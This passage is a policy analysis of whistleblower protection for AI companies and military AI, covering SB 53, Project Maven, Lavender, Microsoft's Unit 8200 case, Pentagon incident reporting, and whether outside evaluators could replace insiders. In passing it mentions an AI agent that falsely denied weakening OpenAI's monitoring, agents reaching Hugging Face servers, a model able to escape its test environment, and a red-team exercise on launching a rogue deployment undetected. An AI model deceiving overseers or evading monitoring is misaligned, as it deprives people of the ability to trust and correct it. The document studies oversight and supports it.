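Some critics think employees would use the law to protect their jobs. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, argued that an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim, quickly obtain a court order and block the firing for months. It reported that some people called the bill the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act". The Hamburg experiment gives this objection some support, because protecting everyone who reported led to many more false reports. But a court order under SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the company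 has broken the whistleblower rules, so proof of having filed a report would not be enough. The law also lets companies dismiss people for unrelated conduct. According to LawAI, California employees in every industry could already seek similar court orders.

Out of Control also objected to the quarterly reports to directors because they would give plaintiffs' lawyers written proof of what the board knew. It predicted that companies would respond with box-ticking, and proposed protecting the reports from disclosure in lawsuits. That would be a reasonable compromise if, as the article suggested, regulators could still read them. A record of what directors knew, and when, would help a regulator find out whether they had ignored a warning.

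Employees might also present ordinary disagreements as whistleblowing. Arguing about risk is part of a safety researcher's job, and a company has to be able to overrule its researchers. The "substantial and specific" standard excludes many of these disagreements, and Bullock and Arnold accepted that it would probably exclude fears about highly speculative harms. Jacob Coxon's post about AI killing everyone would fail the test because it identified no particular danger and went to the public. The two OpenAI employees who warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models would have had a much stronger case if they had taken that warning to a regulator.

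## Military AI: the cases and the classified channels

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that build AI models, but not armies that use them. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that also sells its model to civilians must still send the European AI Office its usual reports, but the Office has no authority to ask what an army does with the model. In the United States, responsibility for checking military use falls to inspectors general, a Pentagon testing office, and the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

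### Who watches military AI

The testing office has lost the most capacity since 2025. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the office reports to Congress every year. It oversees the live-fire tests that James Burton's disclosures led Congress to require. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated work elsewhere in the department and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. AI systems give testers more work than most weapons do, because each update may change how a system behaves.

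The Pentagon's inspector general was among the 18 President Trump removed, though the office kept its legal power to audit AI programmes. In September 2025, Hegseth told senior commanders that he was ending anonymous and repeat complaints to inspectors general, which he said had ruined good officers' careers. A soldier who heard the speech might reasonably doubt that a complaint would be welcome. In June 2026 the House passed an anti-fraud bill that many Democrats opposed, partly because they feared it would increase political influence over inspectors general, according to *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (Newhouse, 2026).

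The office still does some work on AI without waiting for a complaint. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a follow-up evaluation of its AI recommendations on 29 June. (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

In Congress, the armed services committees have the most leverage because they write the annual defence bill. The Pentagon must send Congress a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. That report leaves out software that recommends targets for a person to approve, the military's main use of AI in strikes. Oversight of a single system can be split between committees. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs part of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, and answers to the intelligence committees as well as the armed services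 committees.

Toh and Ayoub (2026) wrote in *The Business of Military AI* that even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and whether they are safe and effective, is often hidden from Congress. The military keeps its AI inventories secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. Toh and Ayoub also questioned whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems.

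### Google and Project Maven

Maven began in 2017 as an effort to use software to identify people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Google was a contractor, but most of its staff did not know this until colleagues discussed it on internal message boards early in 2018 and reporters published the story that March. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and some resigned. Google's managers had described the contract to staff as small, but leaked emails showed they hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

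In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This is still the clearest case of employees changing a company's military work.

The programme continued. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over Google's part, and the military has used Maven to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the system that grew out of it, according to Toh and Ayoub. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The case gets a B (R) for Google's own conduct and a D for military practice. Congress learned little new, because the Pentagon had never hidden the programme's existence.

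### Israeli officers and Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a manual check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

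If the error rate applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. This estimate is rough because the sample and the total may come from different stages of the war.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers may partly be describing the same process, since the officers agreed that a person approved each strike. But they disagreed with the army about whether that approval was a real check. An overseer could not settle this from a rule requiring human approval, but logs showing how long each approval took would help.

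In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, which supports part of the officers' account. No outside body has publicly obtained Lavender's records, and there is no sign that Israel restricted the system because of the disclosure, so the disclosure gets a D.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

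In May 2025, after reviewing its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August, the Guardian and the same two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. They relied on leaked company documents and on people inside both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

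Microsoft opened a second inquiry and announced in September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story. It cut off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from some cloud and AI services because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had examined its own business records and not the customer's data. It thanked the Guardian, whose sources knew things Microsoft could not look up without breaking its privacy commitments.

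This is the most effective military AI disclosure so far, and it came close to meeting two of the conditions drawn from the historical cases. Microsoft could examine relevant records without the unit's consent, and it could withhold a service the unit needed. But the overseer was a company, and it could only end its own involvement. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Microsoft's European servers within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's instead. The disclosure gets a B for its effect on Microsoft's services and a D for its effect on the surveillance.

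### The Gemini support request

A former Google employee complained to the SEC in August 2025 that the company had broken its own AI principles. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), the complaint included internal documents about a customer support request from July 2024. Someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address had asked for help making Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint described as a military contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests.

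Google replied that its staff had answered a general question, as they would for any customer. It said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use.

That defence is weaker than it sounds. The Post found that Google's video tracking service is free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute, so $200 a month would cover about 39 hours of footage. A customer might also run a small trial before a larger purchase. Gemini is a different product, though, and may cost more. The complaint also linked the request to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence.

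The former employee argued that Google had misled investors, because it had included its AI principles in federal filings. The complaint had to rely on securities law because no regulator enforces a company's promises about military customers. The same argument would be much harder to make about later conduct, since Google removed the relevant promise in 2025. The SEC declined to comment, and The Jerusalem Post noted that a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation. The grade so far is a D.

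### Why opposition had less effect in 2026

In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the company to refuse classified military work. A third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The next day Google confirmed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract does not define appropriate oversight, and the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings.

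Employees had less leverage than in 2018 for several reasons, most of them reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Layoffs had made tech workers easier to replace. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had since closed its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly announced it. The letter eventually collected about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, although Google's parent company had more than doubled its workforce.

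The consequences of refusing probably mattered most. In 2018 Google gave up one contract. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court over the label. Google's managers could argue that refusing would put the rest of their government business at risk.

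Opposition still had some effect elsewhere. At OpenAI, which had signed first, at least one senior employee resigned and customers organised boycotts. Altman apologised for how the company had handled the deal and said it would renegotiate parts of it. Google had also withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

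| Disclosure | New fact | Body able to demand records | Decision the organisation needed | Change in statute | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's role and its hopes for growth | No | No | No | B (R) for Google, D for the military |
| Lavender, 2024 | Error rate and speed of human checks | No | No | No | D |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Call recordings on Microsoft's servers | Microsoft, for its own records | Yes, Microsoft's service | No | B for Microsoft, D for the surveillance |
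| Gemini support request, 2025 | Help for a suspected military contractor | SEC, result unknown | No | No | D so far |
| Classified contracts, 2026 | Terms of Google's contract | No | No | No | D for Google, perhaps B for OpenAI |

### What a soldier can do

Suppose a soldier using a targeting tool on a classified network notices that it keeps marking people who turn out not to be fighters, and that reviewers approve its suggestions within seconds.

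She may report it to her commanders, an inspector general or any member of Congress. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Because the details are secret, whoever receives them generally needs both a clearance, which marks a person as trustworthy, and a "need to know", which means needing this particular secret for official work. Members of Congress are exempt from the clearance requirement, but many of their staff have no clearance, and a member on an unrelated committee may have no need to know. She also has to use a secure room or network. The safest route is therefore the Pentagon inspector general's hotline, which can receive classified complaints.

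The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which only people on an approved list may know about. For some of these, it briefs only the chair and the senior minority member of each relevant congressional committee. The Defense Secretary can also stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, though he has to explain this to Congress.

If a service member's commander punishes her for a disclosure, she has one year to file a reprisal complaint with an inspector general. The secretary of her service then decides what to do about the findings. She can appeal to a board that corrects military records, and a federal court can review the board's decision, usually with great deference. She cannot sue her commander for damages.

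### What an intelligence employee can do

An analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who noticed the same thing would use the "urgent concern" procedure, which takes a complaint through an inspector general to the intelligence committees. The complaint has to describe a serious problem, a false statement to Congress or a reprisal. The statute excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An agency could argue that spending 20 seconds checking each target is a policy choice, so the analyst would do better to report the wrong identifications than the speed of the checks.

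The procedure can also be slow, as the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard showed.

Courts offer almost no help, because the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the intelligence agencies. An analyst who suffers reprisal can complain to her agency's inspector general and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. The agency may also suspend her clearance, which cuts her off from the files that could prove her right and usually ends her ability to work. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and lower courts have mostly followed that reasoning.

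Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reported that the administration was considering drastically expanding its use of secrecy agreements with other federal employees. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if their agencies disciplined them for breaking such an agreement.

### What a contractor's engineer can do

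On paper, an engineer at a defence contractor has the best protection of the three. She can report to Congress, an inspector general, congressional auditors, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement or a manager at her company whose job includes investigating misconduct. The law protects reports of gross waste or mismanagement on a defence contract, a breach of law related to one, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It is less clear whether "public" includes civilians in another country. If the tool endangers only them, she would have a stronger claim to protection if she reported a breach of the contract's rules or of the law of war.

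If the company punishes her, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon inspector general. If the department denies her a remedy, or does not decide within 210 days, she can sue the company before a jury.

But she may lose this protection for several reasons:

- **The customer.** The law does not cover contractors' employees who disclose something about an intelligence agency's activities or learned it while working for one. Edward Snowden and Daniel Hale were both in that position. A separate law, passed in 2018, protects such contractors from reprisal, but its remedies run through the executive branch and not the courts.
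- **Her clearance.** If the government withdraws it, the company can dismiss her because she can no longer do the job, and a court will probably not examine the government's reasons.
- **An order from an official.** The law forbids a company to punish her at an official's request, unless the request is a binding order that the official had authority to give.
- **The evidence.** She cannot show secret documents to a lawyer who has no clearance, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence, or even dismiss a case, to protect state secrets.

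The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, would protect contractors from reprisal even when a federal employee orders it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Representative Glenn Grothman, a Republican who presented the bill to the House on 30 November, said an inspector general had found that missing protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. A Democrat also spoke in favour.

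The bill won a voice vote that day. Grothman then objected that too few members were present, a routine way to force a recorded vote, and the House postponed the question. The bill needs a two-thirds majority under the procedure the House was using, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). Because the House version contains amendments, the Senate would have to approve it again before this Congress ends.

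### What an engineer can see on a classified network

All these protections help only if the engineer knows something worth reporting. But military users run models on classified networks that have no connection to the public internet. The Next Web pointed out that Google cannot see what they ask there, what the model answers or what commanders do with the answers. The employees who signed the letter made the same argument, and concluded that Google could avoid contributing to harm only by refusing classified work.

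A company may also find it awkward to ask how the military has used its model. Toh and Ayoub describe reports that US forces used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A Pentagon official alleged that someone at Anthropic then asked Palantir, its partner on classified work, whether Claude had been used. Anthropic denied raising the matter beyond routine technical discussions.

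The table gives a rough idea of what different people would normally know. Actual access depends on the contract.

| | Engineer at the developer, no clearance | Developer's cleared engineer on site | Military user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and known weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Requests to loosen safety settings | If she handles them | Probably | Seldom |
| Questions and answers on the network | No | Some | Her own |
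| What commanders did with the answers | No | Seldom | Sometimes |

An uncleared engineer can still know how the model performed before delivery and whether the company warned the customer about the model's weaknesses. She may also learn that the government asked for a weaker filter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that Google's terms oblige it to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. An overseer could learn something from each request to weaken a safeguard about how the military planned to use the model. Support requests can also be informative, as the Gemini complaint showed, though a customer on a classified network would presumably send them through cleared staff.

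The most important facts may be split between people who never meet. Suppose an engineer's tests show that a model often mistakes farm tools for weapons in blurry video, but she does not know whether anyone uses it on such video. An analyst sees several odd identifications in a month and, unaware of the flaw, attributes them to bad luck. Neither has much to disclose alone, but an overseer who heard from both would know which strikes to examine.

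A company can narrow this gap by placing cleared staff with the customer, as OpenAI said it would under its own deal. Those engineers would see far more, but the military would control their access and could revoke it after a complaint.

### The proposed Pentagon reporting programme

The May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Defense Secretary to set up a single programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. An official chosen by the Secretary would receive the reports, look for patterns and issue warnings.

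The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- seriously degrades a mission's performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last item covers near misses, so the definition is much broader than California's. A vulnerability is a weakness that could affect a mission, compromise a system or lead to unintended behaviour. The engineer could report the farm-tool problem before anyone was hurt, and the analyst could report her odd identifications. The programme must give its staff timely access to logs and model information, which would let them check both reports. When a problem needs a department-wide response, the Pentagon would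 have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

The draft would protect good-faith reports by soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors. It emphasises "non-punitive reporting", much like the aviation system, but its protection is narrow. It bars retaliation only "by the Department", so an engineer dismissed by her company would have to rely on the existing contractor law. It also protects reporters only from penalties based on "that report alone", a harder standard to meet than the "contributing factor" test in other whistleblower laws.

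The programme would be better at finding faulty software than questionable decisions. If Lavender had worked as its commanders intended and they had approved 20-second checks, the checks might not count as an incident, because the draft mostly covers unintended harm and breaches of approved limits. Reports would also go to an official who answers to the Secretary, so this is an internal channel rather than insider disclosure in the usual sense. Congress would get yearly totals, trends and recommendations from 2027 to 2031, but the draft does not require the Pentagon to pass on individual reports.

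Industry lawyers have raised different objections. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the definitions "incredibly broad" and pointed out that the draft leaves "harm" undefined and does not make clear who would have to report. Wiley warned that contractors might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every weakness became reportable, and thought the protection against losing contracts was weaker than companies might hope. The worry about unfinished models is reasonable, since developers expect prototypes to fail. Congress could address this worry by requiring reports only after delivery and keeping earlier ones voluntary.

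A related dispute concerns who controls technical data. Both chambers' bills would presume that the government has broad rights to use whatever contractors deliver, unless the contractor proves otherwise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposed this as a fundamental change to intellectual property rules. Toh and Ayoub doubted that the Pentagon could always examine the systems it buys. Stronger data rights might help it do so, but might also discourage some companies from selling to it.

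Under the same draft, the Pentagon would aim to make new AI models available on its own platforms within 30 days of public release. With a smaller testing office, the military would probably find more faults after it started using a model, and would depend more on its staff and contractors to report them.

The bill that the House committee approved in June included the reporting programme, according to MeriTalk. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but an attempt to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed on a 50–46 vote, POGO (2026) reported. The two chambers were still reconciling their bills in October and had not finished in November. Negotiators could keep, change or drop the programme.

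## Would protections close the gaps?

Legal protection can help with an information gap only if someone inside the company knows the missing fact, the protection makes that person more willing to report it, and the recipient can understand the report and act on it. The table applies these tests to the eight gaps that the reporting rules and the incidents of 2026 revealed. It assumes that a California employee writes to the state attorney general under current law. The fourth column is a judgement, because nobody has measured how protection affects reporting at AI companies.

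| Gap | Who inside knows | Protected now? | Would stronger protection bring more reports? | Could the recipient understand and act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Many research and testing staff | Safety staff only, for a catastrophic danger | Some | Only with technical staff, and with no clear power to act if the company broke no law |
| Test results left out of reports | The testers and their managers | Perhaps, if the omission makes a report materially false | Probably | Yes, with the logs |
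| Near misses | Security and on-call staff | Rarely | Few | Yes, if the report arrives in time |
| Departures from a published framework | Staff who carry out the procedure | Yes | Probably | Yes, by comparing events with the framework |
| Security lapses | Security staff | Only if the lapse breaks the framework or could cause a catastrophe | Some | Yes, but the report itself would be sensitive |
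| When the company found out | Incident responders and lawyers | Yes, if the company missed a legal deadline | Probably, though lawyers owe the company confidentiality | Yes, from dated messages |
| Pressure on safety staff | Those who objected and those who overruled them | Rarely | Some | Seldom |
| What evaluators may see and ask | The evaluators and the company's contact for them | Rarely, and not for telling the evaluators | Probably, if the law covered talking to evaluators | Partly |

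Protection looks most useful for disclosures about dropped test results, departures from a framework and late incident reports. The law already covers some of these disclosures, and a log or a dated message can usually settle who is right. This group includes the disclosure by the engineer whose manager left her results out of the risk summary.

### The three hardest gaps

Protection does little for near misses because the people who see one often decide that it doesn't matter, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, and so have nothing to disclose. Anyone who did worry would also have had to act quickly, because only 46 days passed between the first sighting of OpenAI's agents online and their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, at least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering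 the wrongdoing. That is reasonably fast when the wrongdoing typically lasts about three years, but it could be too slow in a case like this one.

A legal duty on companies to report near misses would work better. It would also make insiders more useful, because hiding a near miss would then be illegal, and California already protects employees who report illegal conduct.

People who have felt pressure to drop a safety concern know what happened, but they often have only a conversation to report. Suppose a researcher tells the attorney general that an executive brushed aside her warning because a launch was close. The executive may remember considering the warning and disagreeing with it. Managers are entitled to disagree, so even a regulator who believed her might have nothing to order the company to do.

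A developer's safety framework could turn this into a question of fact by requiring the company to record each safety objection, the reply and the name of the person who decided. A missing entry would then be a breach that an employee could report with protection. Staff could still keep objections off the record by raising them informally, so the requirement would help only if the company wanted it to work or feared an audit.

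Some evaluators can now say publicly what they asked for and did not get. In November 2026 OpenAI let in a team from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work essential. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms reprinted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined.

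The rule sensibly guards against publishing rumours. But a decision made in a meeting often leaves no independent evidence, so the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, not what the statement was. The employee who works with the evaluators may also know of a log that the evaluators have never heard of, but she has no legal protection if she tells them.

### How many people know

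Suppose each person who knows a fact independently reports it to the overseer with probability *p*. If *n* people know it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the value of *p* at a frontier developer.

| People who know | Overseer hears if each reports with probability 2% | Overseer hears if each reports with probability 5% |
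|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 79% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% |

An overseer has a good chance of hearing about something that 30 people know, even though almost all of them stay silent. But if only three people know, a law that more than doubled each person's willingness to report would still leave the overseer uninformed in about six cases out of seven. A dropped test result may well be known to only a few people, so protection can do only so much to close that gap, even though it is one of the gaps protection suits best.

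The formula also optimistically assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues sign the same contracts, hold equity in the same company and hear about the same dismissals. After OpenAI fired three safety staff in October 2026, the three wrote that communications about the firings were making current employees "afraid to speak", Forlini reported. Homewood and colleagues warned of a "code of silence" and cited a study in which groups acted dishonestly together when they shared a reward, noting that a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward.

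Suppose that 90% of the time something silences all 30 people at once, and that the rest of the time each of them has a 20% chance of reporting. The average person still reports 2% of the time, but the overseer now hears from someone only 10% of the time, about as often as with five independent witnesses.

Suppose a new law raises each person's average chance of reporting from 2% to 5%. If the law only makes people bolder when they already felt free to speak, raising their chance of reporting on those occasions to 50%, the overseer still hears about 10% of the time. If it instead reduces the share of occasions when everyone stays silent from 90% to 75%, the overseer hears 25% of the time. So it matters more to remove whatever keeps everyone quiet together, such as the clause in OpenAI's old exit agreements, than to encourage the few people who were likely to speak anyway.

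Companies also divide up knowledge, often for good security reasons. Suppose that 15 people know a model can escape its test environment, and 15 others know that the company runs this model without a monitor. The overseer needs a report from each group to understand the danger. If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting, the overseer has a 7% chance of learning both facts, compared with 45% if all 30 people knew both. The real chance may be lower still, because someone who knows only one of the facts may not realise there is anything to report. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing.

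Automating research has a similar effect, because fewer people read the logs. The "pacing" letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, as reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Jotautaitė (2026) wrote in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors built from the developers' own models are now the main oversight of agents used internally. If monitors like these replaced 27 of the 30 people who would once have read a model's logs, the overseer's chance of getting a tip at the 2% rate would fall from 45% to 6%. Automation may leave fuller records than people do, which would help an auditor with access to them but not a regulator waiting for a tip.

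AI agents might in principle make reports themselves. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike an employee, answers to at least two parties. It also warns that attackers could exploit a reporting channel built into an agent to extract privileged information. The agent that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring is another reason not to rely on agents' reports yet.

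### Whether other sources could replace insiders

The case for doing without insiders is stronger than it was in 2024. The "Right to Warn" letter, excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, because the companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments. Several laws now require risk summaries and incident reports. Insiders were not the first to disclose any of the five incidents of 2026, though they later supplied important details.

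Evaluators who work inside the companies may close much of the remaining gap. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Evaluators can also find problems that no employee has noticed. For a METR study published in May 2026, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to Wiblin, the tester was told to imagine that he was an evil version of Claude, the company's model, and to work out how to launch a rogue AI deployment without getting caught.

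The witness calculation also supports adding evaluators. If three employees know a fact and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the overseer has a 6% chance of hearing it. Adding one evaluator with a 30% chance of finding and reporting the fact would raise that to 34%, while raising each employee's chance to 5% would raise it only to 14%. These probabilities are invented, but a higher one for the evaluator seems reasonable because finding and reporting such facts is an evaluator's job, while an employee who does so may risk losing hers.

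| Source | Gaps it could narrow without an insider | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Near misses and discovery dates, if the law asks for them | The company leaves something out |
| Audits | Departures from a framework | The auditor does not know what to ask for, or wants to keep the client |
| Evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models, dropped results and some security lapses | The company sets a narrow scope or ends the access |
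| Government testing | What a model can do | The company withholds a model, or the model behaves differently in tests |
| Insiders | Pressure on staff, and omissions by the other four sources | Nobody speaks |

Government testing helps least with the gaps that are hardest to close. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model.

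The main argument for keeping insiders is that the company decides what the other sources see. OpenAI's pilot shows how much this matters. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

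- Apollo Research, with six people for four months, on whether models covertly work against their developers;
- METR, on misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results;
- Transluce, for six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests;
- Goodfire, on the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

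Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. The pilot is a reasonable place to start, but if the worrying behaviour appeared in a different training run, the evaluators might need someone at OpenAI to tell them that they were examining the wrong one.

Evaluators may also be less independent than they look. Homewood and colleagues noted that auditors want to keep large clients and may therefore write overly positive reviews. According to Mowshowitz, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research has a direct interest in the success of embedded evaluation,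 but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence.

Even proposals for much stricter regulation keep a role for insiders. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a system modelled on aircraft certification, in which a company would need a regulator's permission to train a large model and again to deploy it. The first challenge it identified was that a company might deploy a model without permission, for example internally, and it recommended stronger whistleblower protection, among other measures. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has proposed six-monthly risk reports, a system for assigning evaluators so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one, and a government power to block risky models. The proposal also includes whistleblower protections.

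Insiders can make the other sources more accurate even if they never report anything. A manager who knows that colleagues could lawfully contradict a risk summary has a reason to get it right. Estimated accounting fraud fell after the SEC's whistleblower programme began, which is consistent with this effect.

For now, insiders seem necessary as a check on what companies show everyone else. They would matter less if the law let evaluators choose which records to open and take their findings to a regulator. Even then, someone would have to tell the evaluators about conversations that left no record.

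### Costs, and ways to reduce them

A disclosure can expose the secrets a company most needs to protect. Anthropic gave computing and training information as examples of material too sensitive to publish. An office that received reports from every frontier developer would hold secrets about all of them, making it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services and perhaps rival companies. Homewood and colleagues cited a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Without a rate, the count shows that outside access is a real risk but not how large it is.

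The simplest defence is to collect less. The engineer could give the regulator the date of the test and a description of the missing result, without sending any logs. The regulator's staff could then read the logs at the company.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries might check one another's compliance with an AI agreement, suggests similar limits. Employees could be allowed to disclose only a very small amount of information, and the two sides could agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. The inspected side could then learn from its employees if inspectors were pressing them for trade secrets. Every employee could also spend the same amount of time with the inspectors, so that a whistleblower would not stand out.

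Interviewing everyone is impractical at a company with 100,000 employees but feasible for a safety team of 100. Two half-hour interviews a year with each member would take 100 hours in total. The interviews would also make the team less likely to stay silent together, because nobody would have to volunteer information.

The regulator needs an encrypted channel that trained staff check every day, unlike the Australian inbox that received OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

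Loss of candour is harder to prevent. Safety work depends on people voicing half-formed worries, and they may stop if they expect a colleague to disclose what they say. Homewood and colleagues warned that staff who expect a review might move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. They also noted that evidence that a company knew about a harm and did not respond could help prove negligence in court, which gives its lawyers a reason to discourage written warnings.

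A law could reduce the loss of candour by protecting reports of specific tests, events and decisions more strongly than reports of opinions, and by keeping the reports out of most lawsuits. Some loss would remain, but staff also say less when they think the company punishes people for speaking to outsiders, so leaving the law unchanged reduces candour too.

Unfounded reports take up the company's time and can damage the reputation of the people they accuse. The false reports in the Hamburg experiment suggest that the risk is real. Beri and Baker argued that what matters is how often false reports lead to penalties, not how many are filed. If penalties often followed, companies would expect punishment whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the rules.

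Technical staff who can quickly tell a real problem from a misunderstanding would help more than a high legal threshold for reporting. Beri and Baker noted complaints that the SEC's tip-sorting team is severely understaffed, with only 30 to 50 people for tens of thousands of tips a year. If an AI regulator received 50 reports a year and each took three days to investigate, the work would take one investigator 150 working days, which is less than a year. Hiring that investigator could be the harder part, because she could probably earn far more at the companies she would be investigating.

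Congress or a state could also protect employees who give safety information to an outside evaluator that their company has given access. This should put company secrets at less risk than adding another outside recipient would, because the evaluator already works under the company's security and confidentiality rules. But an evaluator may work with rival companies, as METR does with OpenAI and Anthropic, and could carelessly pass secrets between them. Separate teams for each company and the cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols would help.

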